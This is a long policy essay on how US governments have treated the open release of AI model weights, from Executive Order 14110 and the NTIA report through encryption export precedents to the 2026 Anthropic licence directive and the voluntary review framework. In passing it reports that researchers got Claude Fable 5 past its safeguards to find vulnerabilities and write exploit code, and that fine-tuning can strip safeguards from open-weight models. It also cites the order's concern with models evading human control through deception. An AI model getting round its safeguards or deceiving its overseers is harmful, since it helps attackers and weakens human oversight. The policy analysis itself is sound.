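# Open release of AI models and government limits on it: finding flaws versus preventing misuse

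## The 2023 executive order and the two claims about it

Openly releasing an AI model means publishing its working parts, above all the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and change it. With many well-known chatbots, users instead send questions to a company's servers and receive answers, but cannot download the model. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), better known as Executive Order 14110, set off a public dispute in the United States over whether government should limit open release. President Joe Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023.

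Supporters of open release claimed that limits on it would keep the public from finding a model's vulnerabilities, which are flaws in the model or its surrounding software that someone can use to make it fail or cause harm. They argued that if outsiders cannot look for these flaws, the flaws will remain until an attacker finds them. Opponents claimed that publishing a model's details makes it easier for malicious people to exploit its flaws or repurpose it for uses its developer never intended. Both claims appear in *Tensions Between Transparency & Security in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2023 brief from The Soufan Center, a security research group.

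Both claims can be true. Publishing a model could help some people find its flaws and others abuse it, and a government would then have to judge which effect is larger, and for which models. In July 2026 Meta, Microsoft, IBM and others signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter that restated the first claim. They wrote that open models let a broad community "identify vulnerabilities, develop safeguards, and improve them over time", in a passage the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, which did not sign, disputed that open release helps defenders more than attackers, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*.

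### What a model consists of

A developer makes a model with a program called the training code, which feeds the model a very large collection of data and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers the model learns, to improve its predictions. Section 3(u) of the order defines a weight as "a numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine the model's outputs", and a large model has tens or hundreds of billions of them. A second, much shorter program runs the finished model by turning the user's text into numbers, passing them through the weights and turning the result back into text. These two programs, which people write, are the model's source code. The developer also has the training data and documentation explaining how it built and tested the model.

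In ordinary software, the source code determines what the program does, and a skilled reader can find a flaw by reading it. Source code determines relatively little of a language model's behavior, so two models with identical code but different weights can behave quite differently. For example, one may refuse to help with a cyberattack while the other helps.

The weights are therefore much more useful to whoever obtains them than the source code alone, which can't produce a model without the data and a great deal of computing power. Someone with the weights and the code to run them, which is often public, has the model and can run it out of the developer's sight. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further to change its behaviour, at a small fraction of the original cost. This may change a safeguard, such as a trained refusal to help with weapons.

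Developers release models in roughly three ways.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Open-source AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Stay with the developer or its hosting partners | Anyone can download them | Anyone can download them |
| Code that runs the model | Private | Usually public | Public |
| Training code | Private | Often private | Public |
| Training data | Private | Usually private | Public, or documented well enough for others to rebuild the model |
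| Who can change the model | The developer | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone with the hardware |
| Can the developer withdraw it? | Yes | No, copies remain | No, copies remain |

Real releases do not fit neatly into these columns. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, described a gradient from closed to open in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, the notice that opened a public consultation under the order. The Stanford professors Ho and Liang (2024) noted that people apply "open source" loosely to these models, when openness depends on weights, data, documentation and computing power as well as on source code.

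### Code and weights in the 2023 dispute

Much of the dispute was nonetheless framed in terms of "source code". The Soufan Center defined openness as the public release of a model's source code. Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024) described the government's fear in similar terms, saying that open models threaten national security "because the code can land in the hands of bad actors". Yet the order's provisions on open release and on securing models concern weights. When SiliconANGLE (2026) covered the July 2026 letter, its reporter still paraphrased the argument as one about public code, although the letter's title is about weights.

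This matters because the first claim draws much of its force from ordinary software. Martin Casado, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the organiser of an open letter against the order, gave the claim its fullest statement at a Senate forum on 6 December 2023. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, Casado (2023) argued that open source is the software world's version of peer review. He said that thousands or millions of people check each line for flaws, so the community finds and closes gaps quickly, while a flaw in a closed system can go undiscovered for a long time.

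Model weights can't be reviewed line by line the way source code can. Casado addressed this in one sentence, asserting that recent advances had solved the "blackbox" problem, that researchers cannot explain how a model reaches its conclusions. The open letter to Biden contained nearly the same sentence, in which the advances were "ensuring the integrity of open-source code models".

The assertion was false. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of models, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the letter, said he had not proofread it and called the statement "clearly incorrect", but added that he did not care much about that issue. Casado conceded the point later, when pressed. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* records these replies. It appears on If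 Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by critics of advanced AI development, who have their own reasons for stressing how little anyone understands these systems. But the people it quotes include the letter's organiser and one of its signatories, who were contradicting their own letter.

Without that sentence, nothing connects the argument about software to models. The first claim may still be right, since people can find flaws in a model by testing it or by studying its weights with specialised tools. But its supporters need evidence about models and cannot rely on the reputation of open-source software.

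### What the order required

Section 3(k) of the order defines a dual-use foundation model, and the rest depends on this definition. Such a model has learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting hidden parts of the data, so nobody has to label them), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and is applicable across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health and safety, or be easy to modify so that it does. Examples in the order include substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically, and evading human control through deception.

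Parts of this wording bear directly on open release. The definition covers a model that is harmless as published but dangerous after modest fine-tuning, because it includes models that can easily be modified to become dangerous. It also covers models whose developers have added safeguards against the dangerous use, so a company could not take its model outside the definition by training it to refuse.

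A model that fit the definition had to be reported only if it also met technical conditions, which Section 4.2(b) told the Secretary of Commerce to set. Until the Secretary did so, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters had to report them if their theoretical capacity reached 10²⁰ operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of exactly that size would need 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the general model threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. By that estimate, a model with 70 billion weights would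 exceed the threshold only after training on about 240 trillion tokens.

What did companies above the line owe the government? Section 4.2(a), for which Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, lists the contents of the reports:

- current and planned training of dual-use foundation models, with the measures that protect the training process from sophisticated threats;
- who owns and possesses the weights, and "the physical and cybersecurity measures taken to protect those model weights";
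- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system on purpose to find its flaws, and what the company did about them.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to report any test results they already had on biological weapons, finding software vulnerabilities and writing exploits for them, influencing events, and self-replication. Section 4.2(c) told the Commerce Department to propose a similar reporting requirement for cloud providers whose foreign customers train large models.

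Section 4.6 of the order covers open release and requires only a consultation and a report. The White House wrote that making a dual-use model's weights widely available can help innovation a great deal but can also endanger security, for example because people can strip out the model's safeguards. The Commerce Department had 270 days to consult companies, academics and civil society. It was to ask about the dangers of fine-tuning and of removing safeguards, the benefits for research, including AI safety research, and voluntary, regulatory and international ways to manage both the risks and the benefits. The department would then send the president a report with recommendations.

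Section 4.4, which gets less attention, called for a report from the Secretary of Homeland Security on AI and weapons of mass destruction. The report was to include recommendations for regulating or overseeing the "training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might present such risks. That list includes publication, but here, too, the order called for advice and imposed no rule.

### Did the order restrict open release?

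Andreessen Horowitz's open letter went out on 3 November 2023, four days after the signing, according to *The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI* (2024), an article on a University of Minnesota law journal's site. Besides Carmack, the signatories included Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the firm and developer of an early web browser, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, and the economist Tyler Cowen. The Press Herald also listed the heads of the AI start-ups Replit and Mistral and of the e-commerce company Shopify. (LeCun signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* as well, which is a different document.)

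Newsio reported that the signatories called the order's definition of certain models "overly broad" and feared that small companies would face requirements suited to large ones. They also offered to discuss better rules with the administration. The engineer McNamara (2023), a self-described signatory, summarised the security argument in *Open Source AI*: open models let people identify and mitigate vulnerabilities in public, while closed models often lack oversight. This is an enthusiast's paraphrase, but it matches what Casado told the Senate forum a month later.

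Much of the opposition concerned competition rather than finding flaws. Casado told journalists that reporting to the government would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's partner, told Axios that parts of the order were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", meaning that the largest firms had shaped the rules to their own advantage. Even if that complaint is right, it doesn't show whether public release makes models safer.

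The Soufan Center made the strongest claim about the order's effect on openness. Its analysts wrote that one provision requires developers to protect their weights, "effectively restricting developers from open-sourcing their code". The reasoning is that a company that must guard its weights can hardly post them on the internet.

Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, three academic researchers, had come to nearly the opposite conclusion the day after the signing. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, they sorted the policies that could affect openness into six groups and looked for each in the order. They found nothing from the group that worried them most. The order did not require companies to get a license to build or release advanced models, and it did not make developers liable for what others do with a model. They argued that serious enough liability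 would amount to a ban on releasing weights, because nobody can police the use of a file that strangers have copied. The order did require developers to register and report large training runs, but they judged this tolerable because every open model up to that time fell well below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. On balance they thought the order was good news for openness, though much depended on how agencies carried it out.

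The order's text supports Narayanan and colleagues. The provision the Soufan Center had in mind must be section 4.2(a), which requires companies to report their protective measures. It sets no minimum standard of protection and gives the Commerce Department no power to approve or stop a release. A company above the threshold could have reported how it guarded its weights during training and then published them. The Soufan Center's own brief describes the provision more accurately one paragraph earlier, where its analysts list the procedures for securing weights among the things developers must report and say that nobody knew what would follow if the department found a report inadequate. In *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?*, a legal summary for the Lawfare website, Dougall and Ostrowski (2024) likewise treat section 4.2 as a reporting mandate and section 4.6 as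 a consultation. Section 4.6, in which Biden asked whether and how to regulate the wide release of weights, would make little sense if section 4.2 had already settled the question.

The signatories' complaint about breadth is somewhat stronger. "Could be easily modified" is a loose test, and a developer reading section 3(k) alone might well be unsure whether a given model met it. But for the time being, the threshold in section 4.2(b) determined who had to report, and a firm that could pay for 10²⁶ operations in 2023 was not small in any ordinary sense.

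The restrictive reading is plausible only as a worry about where the order might lead. The Secretary of Commerce could change the technical conditions at any time. Two of the reports Biden had asked for could have recommended limits on publication. Narayanan and colleagues themselves thought the registry might lead to licensing or liability, and that developers might keep models just under the threshold to avoid the paperwork. In Casado, Midha and Torenberg's *The State of American AI Policy* (2025), a podcast discussion from Andreessen Horowitz, the firm was still referring to executive orders that "chilled innovation". That claim is about what investors and founders came to expect, so the order's wording cannot confirm or refute it.

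Narayanan and colleagues also pointed to a gap in the registry's coverage. Anyone can cheaply fine-tune a released model into something that behaves very differently, and the new version would never enter the registry because fine-tuning uses far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Section 4.2 therefore did little to address the opponents' fear of repurposing.

*How the White House's AI Executive Order could increase U.S. cyber vulnerabilities* (2023), a commentary from the Washington research institute Brookings, raises a different objection, that the reports themselves are a danger. A government database describing how each company guards its weights would help thieves steal them, and a list of large computing clusters would show an enemy where to aim a cyberattack. The commentary cites the mid-2010s breach of the Office of Personnel Management, in which a foreign state reportedly took the records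 of tens of millions of people. It recommends that the Commerce Department assume spies will get whatever it collects and therefore ask only for general information.

The order left room for that remedy, since section 4.2(a) does not specify how detailed the description of security measures must be. The worry is reasonable, but it concerns models whose developers keep the weights secret, because nobody needs to break in to get weights that anyone can download. The Brookings argument and the case against open release both rest on the premise that details help attackers, but the Brookings argument concerns details of a model's security measures rather than of the model itself.

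### The NTIA's answer and the end of the order

The consultation involved many of the same people. Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, drafted a joint letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, with contributions from the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. According to the Initiative's *Letter to U.S. Commerce Secretary Raimondo urging protection of openness and transparency*, the signatories asked the government to be very cautious in deciding whether and how to regulate the publication of open models.

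The NTIA released its report on 30 July 2024. O'Brien (2024) covered it for the Associated Press under the headline *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI*, with the qualification "for now at least". The central finding, in NTIA's *Recommendations*, was that the evidence on marginal risk was too thin to show either that restrictions on weights were appropriate or that they never would be. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. The agency therefore advised the government to collect evidence on specific risks, compare it against thresholds set in advance, and act when a threshold was crossed and the added risk substantially outweighed the added benefit.

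The agency gave several reasons for this advice. A ban would have cut off the evidence the government most needed, because researchers and regulators learn about open models by having access to them. Restrictions would also have put a heavy burden on everyone who builds on open weights, and would have achieved little unless other countries adopted similar ones. The agency thought that in many cases it was better to act at a later step toward harm, for instance by controlling the physical materials needed for a weapon or by improving the filters that catch fraudulent email.

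The agency also criticized the order's criteria, which lends some unexpected support to the complaint about section 3(k). Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, was too small to meet the definition, yet it beat the older Llama 2 70B, which was large enough, on a number of benchmarks. Some biological design tools had only hundreds of millions of parameters. A threshold based on size misses dangerous small models and, over time, also covers large ones that have become unremarkable.

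The NTIA said that if the evidence changed, the government might require a licence before release, allow the public to use certain models only through hosted services, or forbid public distribution altogether. Such limits would be hard to time, because nobody can reliably remove a capability from circulation once an open-weight model has it. The NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between when leading closed models gain a capability and when open-weight models match it. Officials could test the closed models and use the results as an early warning.

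The plan depends on monitoring, and the NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. Waiting for evidence is a sound policy if the evidence arrives before the release it would have justified limiting. If it arrives afterwards, the option to restrict that the agency deliberately preserved is of very little use for that capability. A supporter of open release could accept the report's facts and conclude that the case for limits had failed, while an opponent could conclude from the same facts that the government was not ready to let the releases continue.

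President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, before the plan it had commissioned could be tested much. He replaced it with an order titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which called for a new AI Action Plan. The administration then asked for public comments on the Action Plan, with open-source development among the topics, as the Open Source Initiative noted in *OSI and Apereo Foundation Respond to White House on AI Action Plan*. The revocation also ended the presidential instruction behind the reporting duties. Executive Order 14110 was in force for about fifteen months and did not require developers to get federal permission before publishing a model's weights.

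## Which government measures limit the release of a model

Executive Order 14110 required some developers to tell the government about their models but left them free to publish. A government can go further by inviting developers to submit a model for review, requiring a licence to share the model with foreigners, or privately pressing a company not to release it. All four measures are called restrictions in public debate, but they have very different effects on a developer who wants to post a model's weights.

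| Measure | What it forbids | Effect on publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Keeping the required information from the government | None |
| Voluntary review | Nothing | Delay, if the developer takes part |
| Export licence | Sending the controlled item to foreigners without permission | A ban in practice, unless the rules exempt published material |
| Informal pressure | Nothing in law | Whatever the developer concedes |

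Export controls could stop a company from publishing a model. Cremean (2026), in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, describes these controls as federal regulations on the cross-border movement of goods, services, technology, information and money. Because anyone abroad can download a file from a public website, officials could treat posting the file as an export. A company that needs a licence to export the file would then also need one to post it, even if it intended the file only for American readers. The US government applied this reasoning to encryption software in the 1990s.

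### The encryption precedent

Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), is the closest American precedent for an executive order that limits the publication of source code. Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and the State Department had long controlled its export as a munition. The order, which President Bill Clinton signed on 15 November, set the terms on which the Commerce Department would take over most of these controls.

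Export rules normally exempt published text, and source code is text. Clinton addressed this in section 1(c), writing that the government had to control encryption software because of its "functional capacity" and not because of any informational value. The software would therefore not count as "technology" under the export rules. The reasoning was that a computer can mechanically turn source code into a working program, so officials could treat the code as the product.

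In section 1(a), Clinton determined that exporting encryption products could harm national security even where comparable products were available abroad, and that officials could not discuss foreign availability in public or in court without revealing classified information. The NTIA's 2024 report took nearly the opposite approach by making marginal risk the main test for limiting a release.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration carried out the order through an interim rule of 30 December, *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). The rule treated posting encryption source code on a website that foreigners could reach as an export, unless the person posting it took precautions to keep them out. A printed book containing the same code needed no licence. The rule could stop online publication because a programmer had to ask permission first and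 officials could refuse.

Two academics challenged US export controls on encryption in court. One of them, Daniel Bernstein, had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley and wanted to publish its source code with a paper explaining it. A federal trial judge ruled that source code is speech and that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning censorship before publication. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed by two votes to one. The majority objected mainly that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and that an applicant could not effectively challenge a refusal in court. It also stressed that it was not calling all software expressive. A few months later the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the opinion never became binding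 precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to put encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export the printed textbook chapter containing the code but needed a licence for the same code in electronic form. The trial judge ruled against him, seeing code mainly as a way to make a computer do something. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed and held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that the government may still regulate what code does if the government's interest is strong enough and the limit is no broader than necessary.

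Neither case ended in a final judgment on the controls, because the government had relaxed them. *Revisions to Encryption Items*, which the Bureau of Export Administration published on 14 January 2000, let people post publicly available encryption source code without a licence, provided they sent the Bureau the web address or a copy.

These cases protect model weights less than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. Both appeals courts relied on the fact that programmers read source code. Nobody reads billions of weights to learn an idea, and most people download them to run the model. A court that followed the Junger decision would probably see weights as more functional and less expressive than code, and might accept a limit on weights that it would reject for source code. The Bernstein majority's complaints about procedure apply more readily to weights, since they concern the power of officials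 more than the kind of file.

### Published information and the January 2025 rule

Except for encryption, the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, do not cover unclassified technology or software that someone has published, meaning made available to the public with no restriction on passing it on. Posting it on a public website counts as publishing. An engineer who needs a licence to email a controlled design to a colleague in Beijing no longer needs one once the owner has posted the design for everyone.

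Under the exclusion, releasing an AI model openly is generally less regulated than exporting it privately, although open release puts the model in far more hands. The government can control the export when a developer keeps its weights private and sends the file to one foreign customer, but posting the weights for the whole world generally takes them outside the regulations. A developer might lose the exclusion if its terms of use forbid people to pass the weights on. The exclusion is itself a regulation, and a president could remove weights from it much as Clinton removed encryption software. The main legal obstacle would then be the First Amendment, though its strength is uncertain after Bernstein and Junger.

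In its final days, the Biden administration chose to leave this exclusion in place. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which dealt mostly with advanced chips, also created the first export control on model weights. It covered weights trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Executive Order 14110. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the rule excluded any model whose weights the developer had publicly released. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since foreigners could already download an equally good model.

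The essay correctly says that the controls applied to a narrow class of models and left most open development alone, but this gap was small at the time. Officials wanted to keep rivals from getting the strongest models, which were closed. Meta's Llama 3.1, the largest well-known open-weight model of 2024, had 405 billion weights and took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, well under half the threshold. The exemption would have mattered much more once open models caught up with closed ones.

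The rule did not last long enough for that. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation", according to *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* from the law and policy website Just Security. Officials adopted a policy of not enforcing the rule, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Even if fully enforced, the rule would not have restricted the publication of weights.

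### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's administration returned to the subject after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its new model Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to help decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

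Trump had declined to sign a very similar order less than two weeks earlier because he was concerned it would stifle innovation. The earlier version gave the government 90 days, which was the only substantive difference that lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine found between the two.

Under section 3(c), Trump's order cannot be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing models. According to an article on Just Security, he could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway, because the order cites no statute that grants the power and the courts would quickly block a permit scheme that lacked statutory authority.

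The 30-day period runs before a model's release to trusted partners. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have exclusive access, so a developer that followed the whole process could hold back a public release for much longer than a month.

The order delays a release only if the developer agrees, and it does not mention open weights. Yet review before release matters most for open-weight models, because their developers cannot withdraw them afterward. Section 4 addresses misuse rather than publication. It requires the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

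Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers doubted that the process would stay voluntary in practice. They thought officials might use the review to extract concessions, and pointed out that classified tests and thresholds would let the government widen its reach without public notice.

### The licence requirement for two Anthropic models

On 9 June Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the general public as a hosted model, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a directive requiring a licence before any export or transfer of either model to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality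 in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a way around the model's safeguards. They prompted Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tested other models on the same material, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration code. One of the models tested was Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer that publishes model weights.

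If Anthropic's claim is right, the directive kept very little from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and the government did not publish a technical case, so outsiders had only Anthropic's tests to judge by. Still, the claim is specific enough for a rival to check. It would not have mattered under Clinton's 1996 approach, which allowed controls even where a foreign substitute existed.

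Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the directive, objected that no developer can make safeguards that nobody can ever get around. The company wrote that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, the same standard would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Fine-tuning can remove an open-weight model's safeguards without any clever prompt, so a comparably capable open-weight model could hardly meet a standard that Fable 5 failed.

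#### The legal objection

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that certain exports need a licence. According to Just Security's analysis, the department has sent such letters fairly often to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but never one this broad. The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's lawyers. One was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation against exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

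They raised several difficulties with these grounds. The act defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using some other item, and the letter did not name an item for which Anthropic's models were necessary. The military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, yet the licence requirement covered every foreigner. Most important, foreigners used these models over the internet and never received the weights. The department had concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access and would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026),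 the secretary had stretched laws about transferring technology to cover the mere use of a model.

The objection about remote access would not help a developer of open-weight models, because a foreigner who downloads weights does receive the file. On that point, the government would have a stronger case against a developer about to post weights than it had against Anthropic. The developer could answer that posted weights fall under the exclusion for published information, and that requiring a licence to publish is a prior restraint of the kind the Bernstein panel condemned. A secret letter with no stated criteria or deadline would be vulnerable to the second argument.

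Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic, had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It asked a court to overturn the directive, arguing that the directive exceeded the export-control statute, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported. The company dropped the suit once Anthropic's models were available again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the law firm that represented it. As with the encryption rules, the government lifted the control before a court ruled on whether it was lawful.

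#### How it ended

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a fragile truce.

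Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small automated system that screens requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report, and said that the classifier did so more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. For future models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, the company promised the government early access to the models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research.

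The directive therefore suspended an existing release for 18 days, but only because the developer still controlled the model. If Anthropic had posted Fable 5's weights on 9 June, a licence requirement on 12 June would have come too late for every copy already downloaded. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, makes the same point about export controls in general and concludes that they can work only at certain chokepoints.

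Mayer Brown's lawyers suggested a more orderly approach, in which the department could define the technical features that worry it and publish a temporary entry on its control list, so that every developer would know the threshold in advance. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that Congress sets out in law and that is based on technical facts.

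### The requests to OpenAI

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's partial exemption, OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned a general release, but officials asked for a limited start after seeing its plans and the models' abilities. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the change bad news. OpenAI did not think that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", as the risk-analysis firm RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) recorded, but it considered cooperation the best way to wider access. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, which meant the request had delayed general release by at least twelve days.

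No published rule required OpenAI to wait. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, attributes the wait to what OpenAI had just seen happen to Anthropic. On this view, the directive turned every later request into an implied threat, so the review was voluntary in name only. The think tank infers OpenAI's motive from the timing, which does not prove it. Its account is still compatible with OpenAI's, because a company that fears an order has good reason to see cooperation as the quickest way to market.

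Critics mostly objected to the lack of rules. According to the business news site PYMNTS, Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to the Biden administration, described to Politico "an opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding what gets approved. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* similarly observed that the administration intervened company by company despite opposing regulation in principle.

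The Center for American Progress accepted that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate. It asked Congress to let a president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. It wanted those protections to cover open-weight models too.

Government pressure can delay an open release as long as the developer complies. It works best on companies that have a lot to lose from a dispute with the US government, such as government contracts or a planned product launch. A foreign laboratory or a loose group of volunteers has much less reason to comply.

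### The unpublished framework and the exemption for open weights

On 4 August, officials described the June order's completed voluntary framework to executives from leading AI companies at the White House. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported its most important feature for open release, the exemption of open models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, drew on American press reports and said that only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking ability would go to the government for testing before release. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would very probably qualify, though developers and officials might disagree about what "state-of-the-art" meant. The exemption covered American open-weight models, but they might face review later if their abilities jumped.

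In this form, the framework did not cover the publication of weights and put the burden on models whose developers could still withdraw them. This is backwards if irreversible releases need the most scrutiny. It makes more sense if American open-weight models are much less capable than closed ones, because the government would then be testing the most dangerous models first.

The provision for a jump in ability is weak because someone has to test an open-weight model before release to detect such a jump, and the exemption removes the government's opportunity to do so. Officials would have to rely on the developer's own tests or discover the jump after people had already downloaded the model. The NTIA's 2024 plan had a similar weakness.

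The exemption may have been brief. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to bring powerful open-weight models into the voluntary testing. Outsiders could not check this against the framework's text, which the White House had still not released in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 13 October, Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the public did not know which models the framework covers. If the change went through, an open-weight developer that took part would face a delay before publication. Declining would break no law, though a developer might consider Anthropic's experience before doing so.

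### Chinese models and the industry letter

The argument over open weights in the summer of 2026 was mainly about China. Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI were offering models nearly as good as the best American ones at a much lower price, and administration officials accused Chinese developers of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI. Washington Has a Different Plan* (2026), relying on Axios, described several options short of a ban: limiting government purchases, issuing cybersecurity warnings, and adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. An article on Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table" and mentions a proposal to make companies liable for hosting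 Chinese models.

These measures would make the weights harder for Americans to use, but none could stop a Chinese company from posting them on the internet. An Entity List designation probably would not stop Americans from downloading open weights, because the list controls what Americans send to a company and not what they download from it. ChinaTechNews nevertheless reported that a designation would effectively block American access to the laboratories' technology. Liability for hosts would go further and could drive the models off American cloud services and download sites, though anyone with a copy could still run it privately. Sanctions might be broader still, but Congress has barred presidents from using the main sanctions law to regulate trade in "informational materials", and no court has decided whether weights are among them.

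The industry replied in July with an open letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations, which warned against broad restrictions on open models. An article on Just Security supports their side with a strategic argument. It argues that most governments, universities and start-ups cannot afford to build a leading model and will adapt someone else's published model, so they would turn to Chinese models if the United States shut down its own open-weight development. This is a good argument against limiting American releases. It is much less relevant to whether Americans should run Chinese models in a power station, which was closer to what officials were considering.

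Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agreed that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but argued that the industry campaign had gone too far. The case against a ban does not justify exempting open models from the duties that apply to closed ones, because the ordinary use of either carries foreseeable risks. The article therefore favours requiring developers of both to reduce those risks to an acceptable level.

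That reply separates two questions that the letter's supporters had an interest in treating as one. But the same requirement would be harder to meet for developers that release their weights. The developer of a hosted model can meet it by filtering requests and closing abusers' accounts. A developer that posts its weights can do neither afterwards, so it would have to make the model itself safe enough or hold it back. For the most capable models, a review with a pass mark could therefore amount to a limit on publication, even if the people who designed it opposed such a limit, while a voluntary review without a pass mark would not.

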